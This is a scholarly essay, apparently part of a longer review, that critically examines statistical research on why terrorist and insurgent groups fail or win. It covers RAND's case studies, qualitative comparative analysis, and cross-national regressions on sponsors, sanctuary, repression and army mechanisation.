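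A death threshold also changes the apparent success rate in their data. They counted a conflict as an insurgency only if it had killed more than 1,000 people, with more than 100 deaths on each side. Of the groups involved in an insurgency, 25% achieved victory, compared with 10% of all groups that ended without splintering. The first figure is higher because it includes only groups that had already grown strong enough to fight a war.

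Jones and Libicki's list also has gaps. It started from a RAND database of terrorist incidents, which tracked only international attacks until 1998. The database relies on media reports, so it was more likely to include a small group in a rich country with many journalists than a similar group in a poor country. The list therefore probably overstates the share of small groups that were in rich countries.

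### Do 90% of groups die within a year?

The best-known estimate of early failure also concerns terrorist groups. In a 1992 encyclopedia article, the political scientist David Rapoport wrote that "perhaps as many as 90 percent" last less than a year. No global dataset of terrorist groups existed at the time, but dozens of later studies repeated the figure, and one raised it to "well over 90 percent". Rapoport's 2004 revision applied the figure only to left-wing groups, but most people citing him missed the change.

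Phillips (2017), in *Do 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year?*, checked the 90% claim against the eight largest global datasets. The share of groups that lasted a year or less averaged 52%, ranging from 25% in Jones and Libicki's data to 74% in another dataset.

The range is wide partly because compilers disagree about what counts as a group. The three datasets with the lowest failure rates each contain around 600 groups, while the three with the highest contain more than 2,000. Phillips suspects that the smaller datasets miss short-lived groups, and excluding those datasets raises the average to 68%. But the larger ones include drug cartels and may count aliases and cells as separate groups, in which case a name used for only one attack would look like a group that died in its first year.

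Jodi Vittori found a first-year failure rate of 59%, more than twice Jones and Libicki's, even though both studies used data that came largely from RAND and covered almost the same years. She used a random sample of 100 groups, but sampling error can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Much of it must come from decisions about which groups to include and when each one began and ended. The 52% average is therefore only a rough estimate, especially since several of the eight datasets share sources.

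The first year is unusually dangerous in both datasets. In Jones and Libicki's data, 25% of groups were gone within a year, and 62% of the survivors were gone before their tenth year, which at a constant rate is about 10% a year. In the other dataset, 74% failed in the first year and 78% of the survivors failed before their tenth, or about 15% a year.

In all four datasets that record motives, left-wing groups were more likely than ethnic ones to fail in their first year. In Jones and Libicki's data, 29% of left-wing groups and 18% of ethnic groups did. We would expect this if kinship ties protect new groups, but ethnic groups may just be more popular with the people around them.

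Phillips's test doesn't show how many attempts fail if we count from when people start organising. These datasets come mostly from records of attacks, so they usually miss groups that police break up before their first attack. Rapoport could therefore be roughly right about conspiracies to form terrorist groups, even if he is wrong about the groups that make the news.

### Preparation, and the government's response

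New groups may fail partly because they start fighting too soon. Blaxland (2018), in *Insurgents, Incubation, and Survival*, collected data on how long 120 insurgent organisations prepared before large-scale fighting began. Almost half took a year or less, and 34 took three weeks or less. Groups that prepared for longer also fought for longer, even after he controlled for the standard explanations. Peru's Shining Path, for example, spent about ten years building a clandestine organisation before it began its campaign of violence. Blaxland blames a lack of planning for Guevara's quick defeat in Bolivia.

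Blaxland's comparison doesn't show that waiting is safer, because it includes only groups that survived long enough to start fighting. It leaves out groups that prepared patiently for three years and were then betrayed, and every extra month gives neighbours another chance to notice and report a group. The long preparers in his data kept their secret, and they may have lasted because they were good at secrecy rather than because they waited. Blaxland also treats a longer war as a better result for the insurgents. That makes sense for groups that would otherwise have died at once, but it would rank a quick victory below a slow defeat.

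RAND's *Understanding Proto-Insurgencies* (2007), by the political scientist Daniel Byman, argues that besides staying hidden, a new group has to create a political identity that people care about, adopt a cause that appeals beyond its own members, outdo rival organisations and find sanctuary. This is in tension with Lewis's view that the cause matters less at first than who hears about it. Byman and Lewis may be describing different stages, since a group of twenty can survive if its relatives keep quiet about it, but it has to persuade strangers to join before it can become an army.

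According to Byman, foreign support can both help and hurt a group, even at this early stage. A sponsor can supply the group and make it harder for the government to gather intelligence. But sponsors often try to control or even weaken the groups they support, and a foreign connection can make a group less popular at home.

He also thinks the government's reaction often matters most to whether a movement succeeds. His journal version, *Understanding Proto-Insurgencies* (2008), adds that new groups often grow into full insurgencies because the government makes mistakes. Getting a group's own community to stop it may take the fewest resources, since people there know who belongs to the group and can help the police make arrests. If the government overreacts, it risks losing that help and can strengthen a group that was too weak to grow by itself.

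## RAND's comparisons of finished insurgencies

A rebel group that survives its first months may fight for decades, and a few such groups win. RAND has compared these larger wars in two studies, *How Insurgencies End*, which covers 89 cases, and *Paths to Victory*, which covers 71. Both leave out most insurgencies that failed early, so they are better evidence about established insurgencies than about new ones.

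The two projects are not independent. Many wars appear in both, and the second project took its cases from a list for which RAND, in the acknowledgements, thanks Martin Libicki, a co-author of the first. If that list leaves out some kind of rebellion, it is probably missing from both projects.

### How nine researchers scored 89 wars

For the 89-case study, RAND started with a list of 127 insurgencies by the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin, dropped some, and added later wars. Nine researchers completed two surveys about the cases. The first, in spring 2006, focused mainly on why governments won or lost, and the second, that autumn, on how the wars ended. Each researcher also decided who had won their assigned wars.

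The researchers based their answers on their own knowledge and opinions, and RAND accepts that this exposes the study to "legitimate criticism". In 2006, for example, they rated the Taliban as marginally competent. By the time the study came out in 2010, RAND considered that rating out of date and possibly wrong even in 2006.

The researchers already knew the outcome of most cases, though not of the Taliban's war. Someone who knows that a group won may remember its leaders as more capable and its sponsors as more generous than they seemed at the time. This error would make every advantage look more closely tied to victory than it was.

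### Does time favour the insurgents?

Many military writers think insurgents win by holding out. The French officer David Galula argued that insurgents can accept a long war because it costs them much less than it costs the government. Thomas Hammes, writing about Iraq, said the insurgent only has to stay in the fight until his opponent goes home.

RAND found little support for this. The median insurgency lasted about ten years, and the insurgents' share of victories was somewhat lower in longer wars. The table below uses RAND's counts of wars still active after a given number of years, excluding those with mixed or unknown outcomes.

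| Decided wars still active after | Government eventually won | Insurgents eventually won | Insurgents' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years (all decided wars) | 28 | 26 | 48% |
| 10 years | 17 | 13 | 43% |
| 16 years | 7 | 4 | 36% |
| 20 years | 7 | 3 | 30% |

The decline is weak evidence, as RAND acknowledges. Only ten decided wars lasted more than 20 years, so one different result would move the last figure to 20% or 40%. Another seven wars were still going on in 2006 after more than 16 years, and their results could change the trend.

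Even a steeper decline wouldn't show that waiting hurts insurgents. Suppose ten strong groups and ten weak ones start fighting at the same time, and the strong ones all win within five years. Only weak groups are left, so the win rate among the remaining wars falls even though no group has become weaker. To find out whether a group gains or loses by holding out, we would have to follow its strength over time.

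RAND's later study of 71 cases shows a similar pattern, with a median length of 11 years for wars that governments won and just under eight for those they lost. This counts against the simple claim that insurgents win if they survive, because many of the groups that governments defeated had survived for over a decade.

### Sanctuary

Insurgents with a willing foreign host won far more often than those with no sanctuary. The table rearranges RAND's counts and adds the percentages.

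| Sanctuary | Insurgents won | Government won | Mixed | Ongoing | Insurgents' share of decided wars | Insurgents' share of ended wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | 20 | 12 | 10 | 4 | 63% | 48% |
| Involuntary | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 50% | 30% |
| None | 3 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 19% | 14% |

RAND's text gives different figures. It says that insurgents with sanctuary won almost half of the wars that were "clearly decided", 23 out of 52. The 23 wins are correct, but only 38 of those wars were decided, and the other 14 had mixed outcomes. The correct share is 61%. RAND also gives groups without sanctuary a one-in-seven chance of winning a decided war, but this is 3 out of 21, which again includes mixed outcomes. They won 3 of the 16 decided wars, or nearly one in five. (Elsewhere the text has 3 out of 22, which doesn't match the table on either basis.)

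These corrections widen the gap between groups with and without sanctuary. If sanctuary made no difference, a gap as large as the one between groups with voluntary sanctuary and groups with no sanctuary would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

The effect of involuntary sanctuary is much harder to judge. RAND says that groups with it did no better than average, but only six of their wars were decided. They won three of the six, so the 95% confidence interval for their true win rate runs from about 12% to 88%.

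RAND suspects that the benefit of voluntary sanctuary may come more from the friendly government that provides it than from the safe place itself. Of the 14 groups with involuntary sanctuary, five had no external support and three had only limited support. These figures include too few groups with a safe camp but no sponsor, and too few with a sponsor but no safe camp, to separate the two effects.

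RAND also concludes that insurgencies "rarely survive or succeed" without some kind of sanctuary. The table supports the claim about success better than the claim about survival. Groups without sanctuary seldom won, but eight of the 29 (28%) were still fighting in 2006, compared with four of the 46 with voluntary sanctuary (9%).

Some of them may have had internal sanctuary, which RAND thinks could be as valuable as the voluntary kind. The table has no row for internal sanctuary, so the evidence for that view comes from individual cases. In Iraq's Anbar province, for example, al-Qaeda in Iraq relied on remote desert and rural areas as well as on Syria. RAND judges that the group's defeat there in 2007 resulted more from losing those areas than from events in Syria. But local militias had turned against the group at about the same time, and more American troops had arrived, so it is hard to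 say how much the loss of sanctuary mattered.

### Sponsors

RAND reports that, in wars with a clear winner, insurgents with a state sponsor won about two for every one they lost. When the sponsor withdrew completely, the ratio fell to one win for every four losses. RAND calls this one of its most statistically robust findings.

The figures for groups that never had a sponsor are less clear. RAND gives their record in decided wars as 3:18, which would normally mean three wins and 18 losses (14% won) but could also mean three wins in 18 wars (17%). RAND must use the second meaning for anocracies (governments that are democratic only in name). It gives their record as 1:7, with another eight wars ongoing or mixed, and it has only 15 anocracies in total. Elsewhere it gives insurgents a 6:1 advantage over anocracies, which also fits one government win in seven.

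Because of the same ambiguity, the win rate after a sponsor's withdrawal could be either 20% or 25%. Either way, groups that lost their sponsors did almost as badly as groups that never had one. This may be because an insurgency organises itself around foreign supplies that it can't easily replace, or because sponsors abandon groups that are already losing. These explanations are easiest to tell apart when a sponsor leaves for reasons unrelated to the group's prospects, as Yugoslavia did during the Greek civil war.

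RAND also thinks reliable support matters more than the number of supporters. In Angola, UNITA had support from more than a dozen countries but no dedicated backer, and the MPLA, which had steadier support, overtook it.

Foreign help seems to do much less for governments. RAND identified 30 wars in which outsiders intervened significantly on the government's side. Governments that received troops or air support did no better than those that received nothing, and those that received only money or advisers did worse. RAND suggests that outsiders often arrive too late, leave too early or make the government dependent on them.

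Selection could explain much of the difference in outcomes between helping insurgents and helping governments. Sponsors may prefer rebels who already look likely to win, but an ally usually steps in because a government is in trouble, as the United States did in South Vietnam.

Foreign troops fighting for the insurgents are a stronger sign that the government will lose. In the 71-case study, RAND found that governments lost every war in which a foreign professional army fought alongside the rebels, unless another foreign army fought for the government. Governments with outside help won almost as often as those without it.

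### Strength and terrorism

According to RAND, insurgents don't have to be militarily strong to win, and strength can even hurt them. Its examples are Colombia's FARC and the Tamil Tigers, which became so threatening that their governments reorganised and fought back harder. However, Jones and Libicki found that terrorist groups with more than 10,000 members won most often. A threatening group may provoke a stronger response and still be better off than a small one. RAND's two examples can't show whether strength hurts insurgents on balance, because RAND chose them knowing that both governments had recovered.

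In its 71-case study, RAND found that no government won unless it was strong enough by the decisive phase of the war to force the insurgents to fight as guerrillas. Governments therefore seem to need military superiority to win, but Batista's army had it in Cuba and still lost.

Insurgents also did better when they avoided killing civilians. In RAND's data, groups that used terrorism selectively won 14 times and lost 8, while groups that used it indiscriminately won 5 times and lost 11. Indiscriminate attacks may have turned people against the insurgents, but RAND notes that such attacks are often a sign of weakness, so some of these groups may already have been losing.

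Each of these comparisons covers one advantage at a time. When RAND applied them to the Taliban, it listed the odds for sanctuary, foreign support, terrorism and several other factors, but said it could not tell which mattered most. Multiplying the odds together would be wrong, because they all come from the same wars and the advantages often occurred together. In an appendix, RAND does put several factors into one regression. But a common rule of thumb is that a regression needs about ten cases of the rarer outcome per variable, and the data include only 26 insurgent wins, enough to handle two or three variables reliably.

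### Seventy-one wars in phases

Paul and colleagues scored each of their 71 wars on nearly 300 factors, and RAND's companion volume of case studies summarises the results. They also divided each war into one to five phases, 204 in all, and recorded which side had the upper hand at the end of each phase.

In RAND's comparisons, early success was a poor predictor of who would win, and an insurgency could do well for years and still lose. In the 29 wars that governments won, the insurgents came out ahead in 32 of the 58 phases before the final one. Only nine of those governments led throughout.

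RAND's researchers used only 59 "core" wars for most of the analysis. They excluded one war with an unclear outcome and 11, including Algeria, Kenya and Palestine, in which they thought the end of colonialism or apartheid had decided the result. Their totals imply that insurgents won 11 of the 12 excluded wars. Insurgents won 59% of all the wars and 53% of the core wars.

It makes sense to exclude these wars, because advice on policing villages might not have saved an empire that voters at home no longer wanted. But it's hard to say which governments were fighting "against the tide of history" until we know which ones lost. The exclusion also removes wars in which political pressure mattered more than events on the ground, so the remaining results may understate how often insurgents win through political pressure.

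### What a truth table shows

Paul and colleagues analysed the core wars with qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), which the sociologist Charles Ragin developed for comparing a moderate number of cases. Researchers use QCA to find combinations of conditions that go with an outcome, whereas ordinary statistics estimates how much each factor adds on average.

*qca for field research* (2025) describes the first steps. A researcher lists each case as a set of conditions and an outcome, then groups cases with the same conditions into the rows of a truth table. In the simplest version, each condition is either present or absent.

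RAND's best-known finding is that cutting insurgents' tangible support matters more than winning over the population. RAND gives enough figures to rebuild a truth table for this finding. The second and third rows come directly from its summary, and the other two follow by subtraction, assuming that each of the 59 wars fits one of the four rows.

| Government substantially cut the insurgents' tangible support | Majority supported the government | Wars | Government won |
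|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 16 | 16 |
| Yes | No | 14 | 12 |
| No | Yes | 3 | 0 |
| No | No | 26 | 0 |

The government always won in the table's first row, where it cut tangible support and had the majority's support. It won 12 times out of 14 in the second row, where it cut tangible support but lacked the majority's support. If a researcher accepts 12 out of 14 as close enough to always, the two rows can be combined, and popular support drops out because it is the only difference between them. The simplified result is that the government won when it cut tangible support, whether or not most people were on its side.

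A stricter researcher would treat the second row as a contradiction, because the same conditions led to both victory and defeat. The usual remedy is to add conditions until the winners and losers fall into different rows. Paul and colleagues found three conditions that separated them. Every winning government reduced the insurgents' tangible support, showed commitment to defeating them and adapted when they changed tactics, while no losing government did all three.

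### Does popular support matter after all?

In 17 wars in the rebuilt table, popular support favored one side and tangible support favored the other. The side with the advantage in tangible support won 15 of them. This is good evidence that a government can beat a popular insurgency by cutting off its supplies, and that popularity doesn't save a government that leaves the insurgents' supplies intact, although only three of the wars bear on the second point.

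Popular support may matter more than it appears to in the table. Governments with majority support won 16 of 19 wars (84%), and the others won 12 of 40 (30%). Popular governments also cut the insurgents' supplies in 84% of their wars, compared with 35% for unpopular ones. Perhaps people who liked the government gave the insurgents less food and the army more information, which helped cut off the supplies. If so, popularity did help governments win, and it seems to add little only because the table already accounts for its main effect, the loss of supplies.

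Causation could also run the other way. A government that has nearly cut off an insurgency may attract supporters who want to be on the winning side.

### Twenty-six practices that never miss

RAND's scorecard gives a government one point for each of 15 good practices and subtracts one for each of 11 bad ones. In the 59 core wars, every losing government scored between −11 and −1, and every winning government scored between 2 and 15.

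This result is less impressive than it sounds, because there were many factors to choose from and few wars. If all 300 or so factors were coin flips, unrelated to who won, adding up the 26 that best fit the 59 outcomes would still put roughly 55 of the wars on the correct side. The earlier study, RAND's *Victory Has a Thousand Fathers*, had 76 factors for only 30 wars.

That calculation exaggerates the problem for RAND, because it didn't choose its practices at random. RAND says the practices in the 30-case version were generally considered good or bad. The larger study also tested them on new wars, 29 of which are in the core set, and the pattern held. But the list of bad practices changed from 12 items to 11 between the two studies, so this wasn't a completely clean test.

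More seriously, some items on the scorecard come close to describing victory. A government gains points if it expands its secure areas and if people there feel safe, and loses points if the insurgents start most of the fighting. RAND took the scores from the decisive phase, when the winning side would be doing well on many of these measures almost by definition.

The researchers also knew who had won when they judged whether a government was committed and adaptable. Researchers who know that a government collapsed will find it easier to conclude that its leaders were never serious about winning. RAND responds to the charge that its finding on commitment is obvious by pointing to several wars in which a foreign ally sent motivated, professional troops to help a government that lacked resolve, and the government lost every time. This is a fair answer to the claim that commitment just means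 having a good army, but it doesn't address the problem of hindsight.

Vietnam shows how much the date of scoring can matter. In the year after the Viet Cong's Tet Offensive of 1968, a programme that encouraged insurgents to change sides reported that annual defections had risen from about 18,000 to more than 40,000. RAND treats this rise as a warning, because many observers took it as a sign that South Vietnam was winning. Someone scoring the war in 1969 could reasonably have concluded that the Viet Cong were losing recruits and the government was adapting, but the figures looked much less important after South Vietnam fell in 1975.

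Another problem is that it is hard to tell from RAND's results which practices matter. RAND found strong support for 17 of the 24 approaches to counterinsurgency it tested, including development, border control, better intelligence and unity of command. It says this is because effective practices "run in packs". Governments that do one thing well tend to do many things well, so each practice would be associated with winning even if only a few made a difference. General competence could also explain both the good practices and the wins.

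*Between Large-N and Small-N Analyses* (2013) also analysed the data used in *Paths to Victory*. It applied four methods to the original 30 wars, from narrative history to a clustering algorithm. Using several methods guards against a result that depends on one of them, but it can't correct scoring errors, because all four used the same cases.

In the 89-case study, RAND warns against using an average to predict a particular war. In the 71-case study, it says the data are too coarse to show how many soldiers a government needs per insurgent, and that even a practice every government should follow will look different in each country.

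It also estimates that wars last a median of about six more years after a government achieves a positive balance of practices. That figure covers only governments that eventually won, and leaves out any that reached a positive balance, slipped back and lost, so it isn't a forecast for a government that has just improved its methods.

### Can governments win by repression?

One of the main findings of *Qualitative Comparative Analysis of 30 Insurgencies, 1978-2008* (Paul, Clarke and Grill, 2012) is that "repression wins phases, but usually not cases." Governments that fought brutally often gained the upper hand for a while but usually went on to lose.

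The larger study found a similar pattern. Of the 33 governments that used both collective punishment and escalating repression, an approach RAND calls "crush them", 10 won (30%), compared with 18 of the other 26 governments in the core set (69%).

RAND also separated "iron fist" campaigns, which concentrated on destroying the insurgents, from campaigns that gave at least equal attention to people's reasons for rebelling. It reports that governments won 32% of the 44 iron-fist campaigns and 73% of the 15 others. Those percentages imply 25 government wins, but the scorecard results show 28. Even if all three missing wins belong to the iron-fist group, its success rate rises only to 39%, still far below 73%.

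The political scientist Jacqueline Hazelton disagrees about what wins these wars. In *Bullets Not Ballots* (2021), she argues that governments defeat insurgencies by using force, including against civilians, and by making deals with rival elites such as local strongmen, who can bring fighters and information. She studied five wars that many people regard as successes for good government: Malaya, Greece, the Philippines, Oman and El Salvador. In her account, the reforms were slight or came too late to explain the victories. She argues that the governments won by controlling civilians closely enough to cut the insurgents off from supplies, and then breaking them militarily.

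Hazelton and RAND agree on more than their slogans suggest, and neither thinks a government can win by good works alone. As her theory would predict, 12 governments beat popular insurgencies after cutting the insurgents' supplies. RAND adds that the iron-fist governments that won also reduced support for the insurgents, and that the successful campaigns that addressed people's grievances still fought the insurgents.

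Hazelton and RAND also ask different questions. Hazelton asks how governments won, while RAND asks how often an approach succeeds, which requires also counting the governments that tried it and lost. RAND's figures partly support Hazelton's answer, since iron-fist campaigns produced at least half of the government victories in its data. But 23 governments used collective punishment and escalating repression and lost, and a study of only winning governments would miss them.

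But RAND's success rates don't show that repression caused the defeats. Governments may become more brutal when they are losing or facing an especially strong insurgency. Repression would then be correlated with defeat even if it slightly improved the government's chances. A government facing a weak rebellion might also have less need for repression, which would make restraint look more effective than it was.

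RAND didn't test the other half of Hazelton's argument, because none of its 24 approaches is a bargain with rival elites. The closest approach, amnesties and rewards, had only minimal support, and it is quite different from offering those elites a share of power.

The main remaining disagreement is about reform. RAND found that significant government reforms were associated with shorter wars and, in a more limited analysis, with longer peace after a government victory. Hazelton thinks people have credited reform with victories that force had already won. All five wars she studied are in RAND's core set, so studying more wars of the same kind wouldn't resolve the disagreement. Researchers would have to establish, for each war, whether the reforms came before or after the insurgents began to lose.

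## Cross-national statistics on sponsors, bases and strength

RAND's counts compare insurgencies on one advantage at a time, but groups with one advantage often have others. Researchers can use regression to separate the effects of these advantages. They measure several characteristics of many wars and estimate how the outcome varies with one characteristic among wars that are alike in the others.

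Suppose that 100 strong rebel groups each have a 60% chance of winning, 100 weak groups each have a 10% chance, and foreign help makes no difference. Sponsors prefer groups that are likely to win, so they choose 80 of the strong groups and 20 of the weak ones. About 50 of the 100 sponsored groups will win, compared with about 20 of the 100 others. A simple count would make it look as if sponsors more than double a group's chances. A regression that includes strength compares groups of equal strength, and the gap disappears.

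The gap disappears only because the researcher measured strength. If sponsors know something about a group that is not in the dataset, such as how good its commanders are, the gap remains however many wars the researcher adds. The timing of the measurement also matters. Some groups are strong because a sponsor armed them, so comparing groups that were equally strong after the weapons arrived would hide much of the sponsor's effect.

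### How sponsors choose

Foreign help looks more useful than it is when sponsors pick likely winners, and less useful when they rescue groups in trouble. Some evidence supports both patterns. Byman notes that terrorist groups are poor bets, especially at first, and that their enemies may punish a sponsor. Yet many regularly receive state support because they serve the sponsor's strategy. Such a sponsor may be satisfied if its client keeps a rival's army busy, even if the client never wins.

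In *Explaining External Support for Insurgent Groups* (2011), Idean Salehyan, Kristian Gleditsch and David Cunningham found that moderately strong rebel groups were the most likely to have a foreign backer. They argue that the weakest groups have little to offer a sponsor, while the strongest can do without one and refuse its conditions. Since most rebel groups are weak, sponsored groups would be stronger than average even before any weapons arrived. But they also found that rebels were more likely to get foreign help when the government had it too, which could make it harder for those rebels to win.

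The collapse of the Soviet Union is an imperfect test of what sponsors contribute. Rebels lost Soviet aid for reasons unrelated to their own prospects, but governments lost it too, so the collapse changed both sides of many wars at once.

### Poverty and mountains

*Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and Laitin, 2003) contains the best-known regression in this field. It covers 161 countries from 1945 to 1999, a period with 127 civil wars, and estimates the odds that a civil war begins in each country in each year.

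"Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War" found that $1,000 less income per person was associated with 41% higher odds of a civil war starting in a given year. A country near the bottom of the income range had an 18% chance of a new civil war over a decade, compared with 11% at the median and 1% near the top. Terrain mattered less. A country that was about half mountainous had a 13% chance over a decade, compared with 6.5% for a similar country with almost no mountains. Ethnic and religious diversity did not help predict which countries were at risk.

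Fearon and Laitin use low income mainly as a sign of a weak state, one with poor local policing and an army that retaliates brutally against the wrong people. They also think a government can weaken suddenly, for example when it loses a foreign patron. The economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler instead attribute the correlation between low income and civil war to poor people giving up less when they leave their jobs to fight. The regression can't separate these explanations, because poor countries tend to have both weak police forces and people who would give up little by joining a rebellion.

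The study also can't separate starting a rebellion from surviving its first months. A conflict enters the data only if it kills at least 1,000 people, so a "new war" is a rebellion that someone started and the government failed to stop early. Poor countries may have more attempted rebellions, or they may have the same number and stop fewer of them. Lewis's work in Uganda suggests the second effect could be large.

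### Bases across a border

Salehyan's *Rebels without Borders* (2009) found that more than half of the rebel groups active since 1945 had used territory outside the country they were fighting in. Rebels were more likely to have bases abroad when a neighbouring state was too weak to expel them or was hostile to their government. Wars lasted longer when rebels had such bases.

His explanation is that a border stops an army more effectively than it stops a guerrilla band. Soldiers who chase rebels into another country risk a war with that country, so a government with plenty of troops may still be unable to use them. Foreign bases can protect rebels even from a state that is strong at home. A study that looked only at each country's own income and mountains would not detect this effect.

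Losing can also cause a group to move abroad. Some of the failed groups in Lewis's Ugandan data fled across a border because the government had found them. If many groups with foreign bases moved there because they were losing, a regression will understate how much the bases help. But only a group with some money and organisation can move its fighters to another country and feed them there, which biases the estimate upward.

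### Strong rebels and hidden rebels

Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan (2009), in *It Takes Two*, objected that most statistical studies described the country and left out the rebels. They treated each pairing of a government and a rebel group as a separate case. The conflict over Mindanao in the Philippines counts as three cases because the government faced three groups there. One signed an autonomy agreement in 1996 while the other two kept fighting. The data cover 404 pairs in 273 conflicts since 1945, and a conflict needs only 25 deaths in a year to be included.

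They distinguish a group's power to hurt the government from its power to evade it. Colombia's FARC was much better at evading the government than at hurting it. It could not take major cities, but the army could not clear it out of its rural territory either. They expected groups that could hurt the government to fight short wars, because the government would have to make concessions or might lose outright, and groups that could only evade the army to fight long ones.

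To test this, they used a Cox model, which compares each group whose fight ends with all the others that had been fighting for as long and were still fighting. The table converts their estimates into relative rates of ending. A rate of 2 means a fight is twice as likely to end at any given moment, whatever the outcome.

| Characteristic | Relative rate of ending | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
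| Rebels stronger than the government | 3.1 | 1.5 to 6.2 |
| Rebels about as strong as the government | 1.4 | 0.95 to 2.2 |
| Rebels control territory | 0.62 | 0.45 to 0.85 |
| Rebels have a legal political wing | 1.8 | 1.1 to 2.8 |
| Another rebel group is fighting in the same conflict | 0.67 | 0.52 to 0.87 |
| Country is a democracy | 0.29 | 0.19 to 0.46 |

The first two rows compare the rebels with groups weaker than the government. The weaker groups made up almost 90% of the observations, so the estimate for stronger rebels depends on few cases.

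As expected, strong rebels fought shorter wars, and rebels who held territory fought longer ones. Holding territory was almost uncorrelated with the separate measures of military strength, so it isn't just another sign of a powerful group.

Strong groups also won much more often. In a second model, which predicts how each fight ends, the odds of a rebel victory rather than another year of fighting were about 11 times higher for groups stronger than the government than for weaker ones, and nearly four times higher for groups at parity. This result may be partly circular, because one measure of strength in *It Takes Two*, fighting capacity, covers whether a group could win major battles, and a group that wins major battles is already closer to winning the war. The overall strength rating could have a similar problem if it reflects how the fighting went.

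Holding territory did not clearly help rebels win. The estimated odds of victory were 26% lower for groups that held it, but the confidence interval runs from about a third to 1.7 times the odds of other groups. Cunningham and colleagues expected wars in which rebels held territory to die down without a result, but these wars mostly continued.

### The long fall in government victories

Governments used to beat insurgents much more often. *Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson 2009) covers 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005. Governments won about four in five before the First World War and about two in five after it. The other three in five include wars in which the government had to meet some of the rebels' demands, as well as outright rebel victories.

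Lyall and Wilson argue that motor vehicles made armies worse at fighting insurgents. Nineteenth-century soldiers marched through villages and got much of their food there, so they had to deal with the villagers. Soldiers who drive out from a base with their own supplies learn much less about who is an insurgent and who isn't. They then punish and reward the wrong people, which can create more insurgents. In Kress and Szechtman's equations, this would be a fall in µ, the share of an army's fire that intelligence guides to real guerrillas.

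They measured mechanisation by the number of soldiers per vehicle in a country's army. Governments with more mechanised armies were more likely to lose, as were foreign occupiers and governments whose opponents had outside support. Rough terrain had no clear effect on who won. This doesn't contradict Fearon and Laitin, because mountains could hide a rebellion in its first year without helping it take a capital.

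No army had many vehicles before 1914, so comparing mechanised with unmechanised armies largely means comparing the twentieth century with the nineteenth. Many other things changed at about the same time, which weakens the argument.

In *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, MacDonald (2013) thinks the important change was in colonial politics. In the nineteenth century, European powers accepted each other's empires and did not arm each other's rebels. They could also choose where to expand, and tended to pick places where they had local allies. After 1918, colonial rule lost legitimacy, rebels could find foreign backers, and voters at home cared less about distant possessions. Empires also had to defend every colony they held, including those where they had few local allies.

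According to a summary by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, MacDonald's regressions show that governments were significantly more likely to lose colonial insurgencies fought after 1918. They did better in new colonies than in old ones, and in places that had been less developed before colonisation. Empires that were still expanding also won more often, but this result was not statistically significant in the full model. MacDonald's result for 1918, like Lyall and Wilson's for vehicles, has more than one possible explanation. The end of the First World War marked both a shift from horses to engines and a change in the colonial order, so the regressions can't show which change made governments lose more often.

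Comparing units within one war avoids this problem. Lyall and Wilson compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004 and concluded that the heavily mechanised one did worse, but the divisions also had different commanders and operated in different districts. By contrast, Van Wie and Jacob Walden later compared units in Iraq by district and month from 2004 to 2008 and found that mechanised ones caused fewer civilian casualties than units on foot. They suggest that armour lets soldiers wait and check before they shoot, whereas soldiers in the open have to fire back at once. Marius Mehrl used data from many conflicts between 1986 and 2016 and found no significant relationship in either direction.

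These replies are about civilian casualties, but an army that kills few civilians can still fail to find the insurgents. Van Wie relies on case studies to assess effectiveness. The main one is an armoured brigade that arrived in Ramadi in 2006, when insurgents controlled most of the city and made close to 100 attacks a day. The brigade used its tanks to clear districts, then set up 12 outposts and sent out more foot patrols, and violence fell steadily over nine months. He concludes that how an army uses its units matters more than how many vehicles they have. But the revolt of Anbar's militias against al-Qaeda in Iraq probably also helped reduce the violence.

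### When sponsors do harm

Foreign help can also leave a group worse off. Carter (2012), in *A blessing or a curse?*, collected data on state support for terrorist groups and distinguished resources from safe havens. Resources helped groups hold together, but groups with a haven from their sponsor were more likely to be destroyed by force by the government they were attacking.

Carter's explanation is that the host knows where the group is, and the target government can threaten to punish the host for sheltering terrorists. A host that fears this has a reason to pass on what it knows. The group has escaped the police in one country but now depends on another government, which may value its own safety more than the group's.

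The correlation could also arise without any betrayal. The groups that most need a haven abroad are often those a capable government is already hunting, and that government might have destroyed many of them anyway. Carter's argument would be stronger if the risk rose when the host came under pressure, not just when the group moved in.

The effect of foreign support also depends on its kind. Katherine Sawyer, Kathleen Cunningham and William Reed found in *The Role of External Support in Civil War Termination* (2017) that wars were less likely to end when rebels received money or weapons from abroad, but that foreign troops did not have this effect. They argue that rebels can use money for almost anything, while troops are easier to see and count. Money therefore makes it harder for the government to tell how strong the rebels will become, and harder for the two sides to agree on terms.

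This seems to conflict with *It Takes Two*, in which fights ended more than six times as fast when the rebels were very good at getting weapons. However, that rating was relative to the government, and rebels received it in only 1.5% of the observations. The estimate also has a wide confidence interval, from 1.7 to 26 times as fast. Perhaps an ordinary supply of weapons keeps a weak group fighting, and only an exceptional supply lets it bring the war to a decisive end. An ordinary supply would satisfy a sponsor that wants to exhaust a rival, but it leaves the rebels in a long war they may never win.

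Sponsors may also make peace less durable. In *The Legacy of Foreign Patrons* (2017), the political scientist Niklas Karlén found that fighting was more likely to resume soon after a war ended if the rebels had had foreign support. Years of support mattered more than having several sponsors at once, which fits RAND's impression that one reliable sponsor is more useful than many. Karlén has also studied why sponsors withdraw, which bears on whether their departure causes groups to lose or they tend to leave groups that are already losing.

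### How common are sponsors and rebel victories now?

State sponsorship was common after the Cold War. A 2001 RAND survey, *Trends in Outside Support for Insurgent Movements*, judged that states had played a major part in 44 of 74 insurgencies active in the 1990s (59%). The most detailed record since then is the Uppsala programme's External Support Dataset, which covers 1975 to 2017. It includes support from non-state groups as well as governments, so it counts as sponsored some rebels that RAND's figure would leave out.

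Rebel victories are rare in any one year. The outcome model in *It Takes Two* uses 2,201 observations, each covering a year or less of one group's fight. Rebels won in 46 of them (about 2%), the government won in about 3%, and the fighting continued in 87%.

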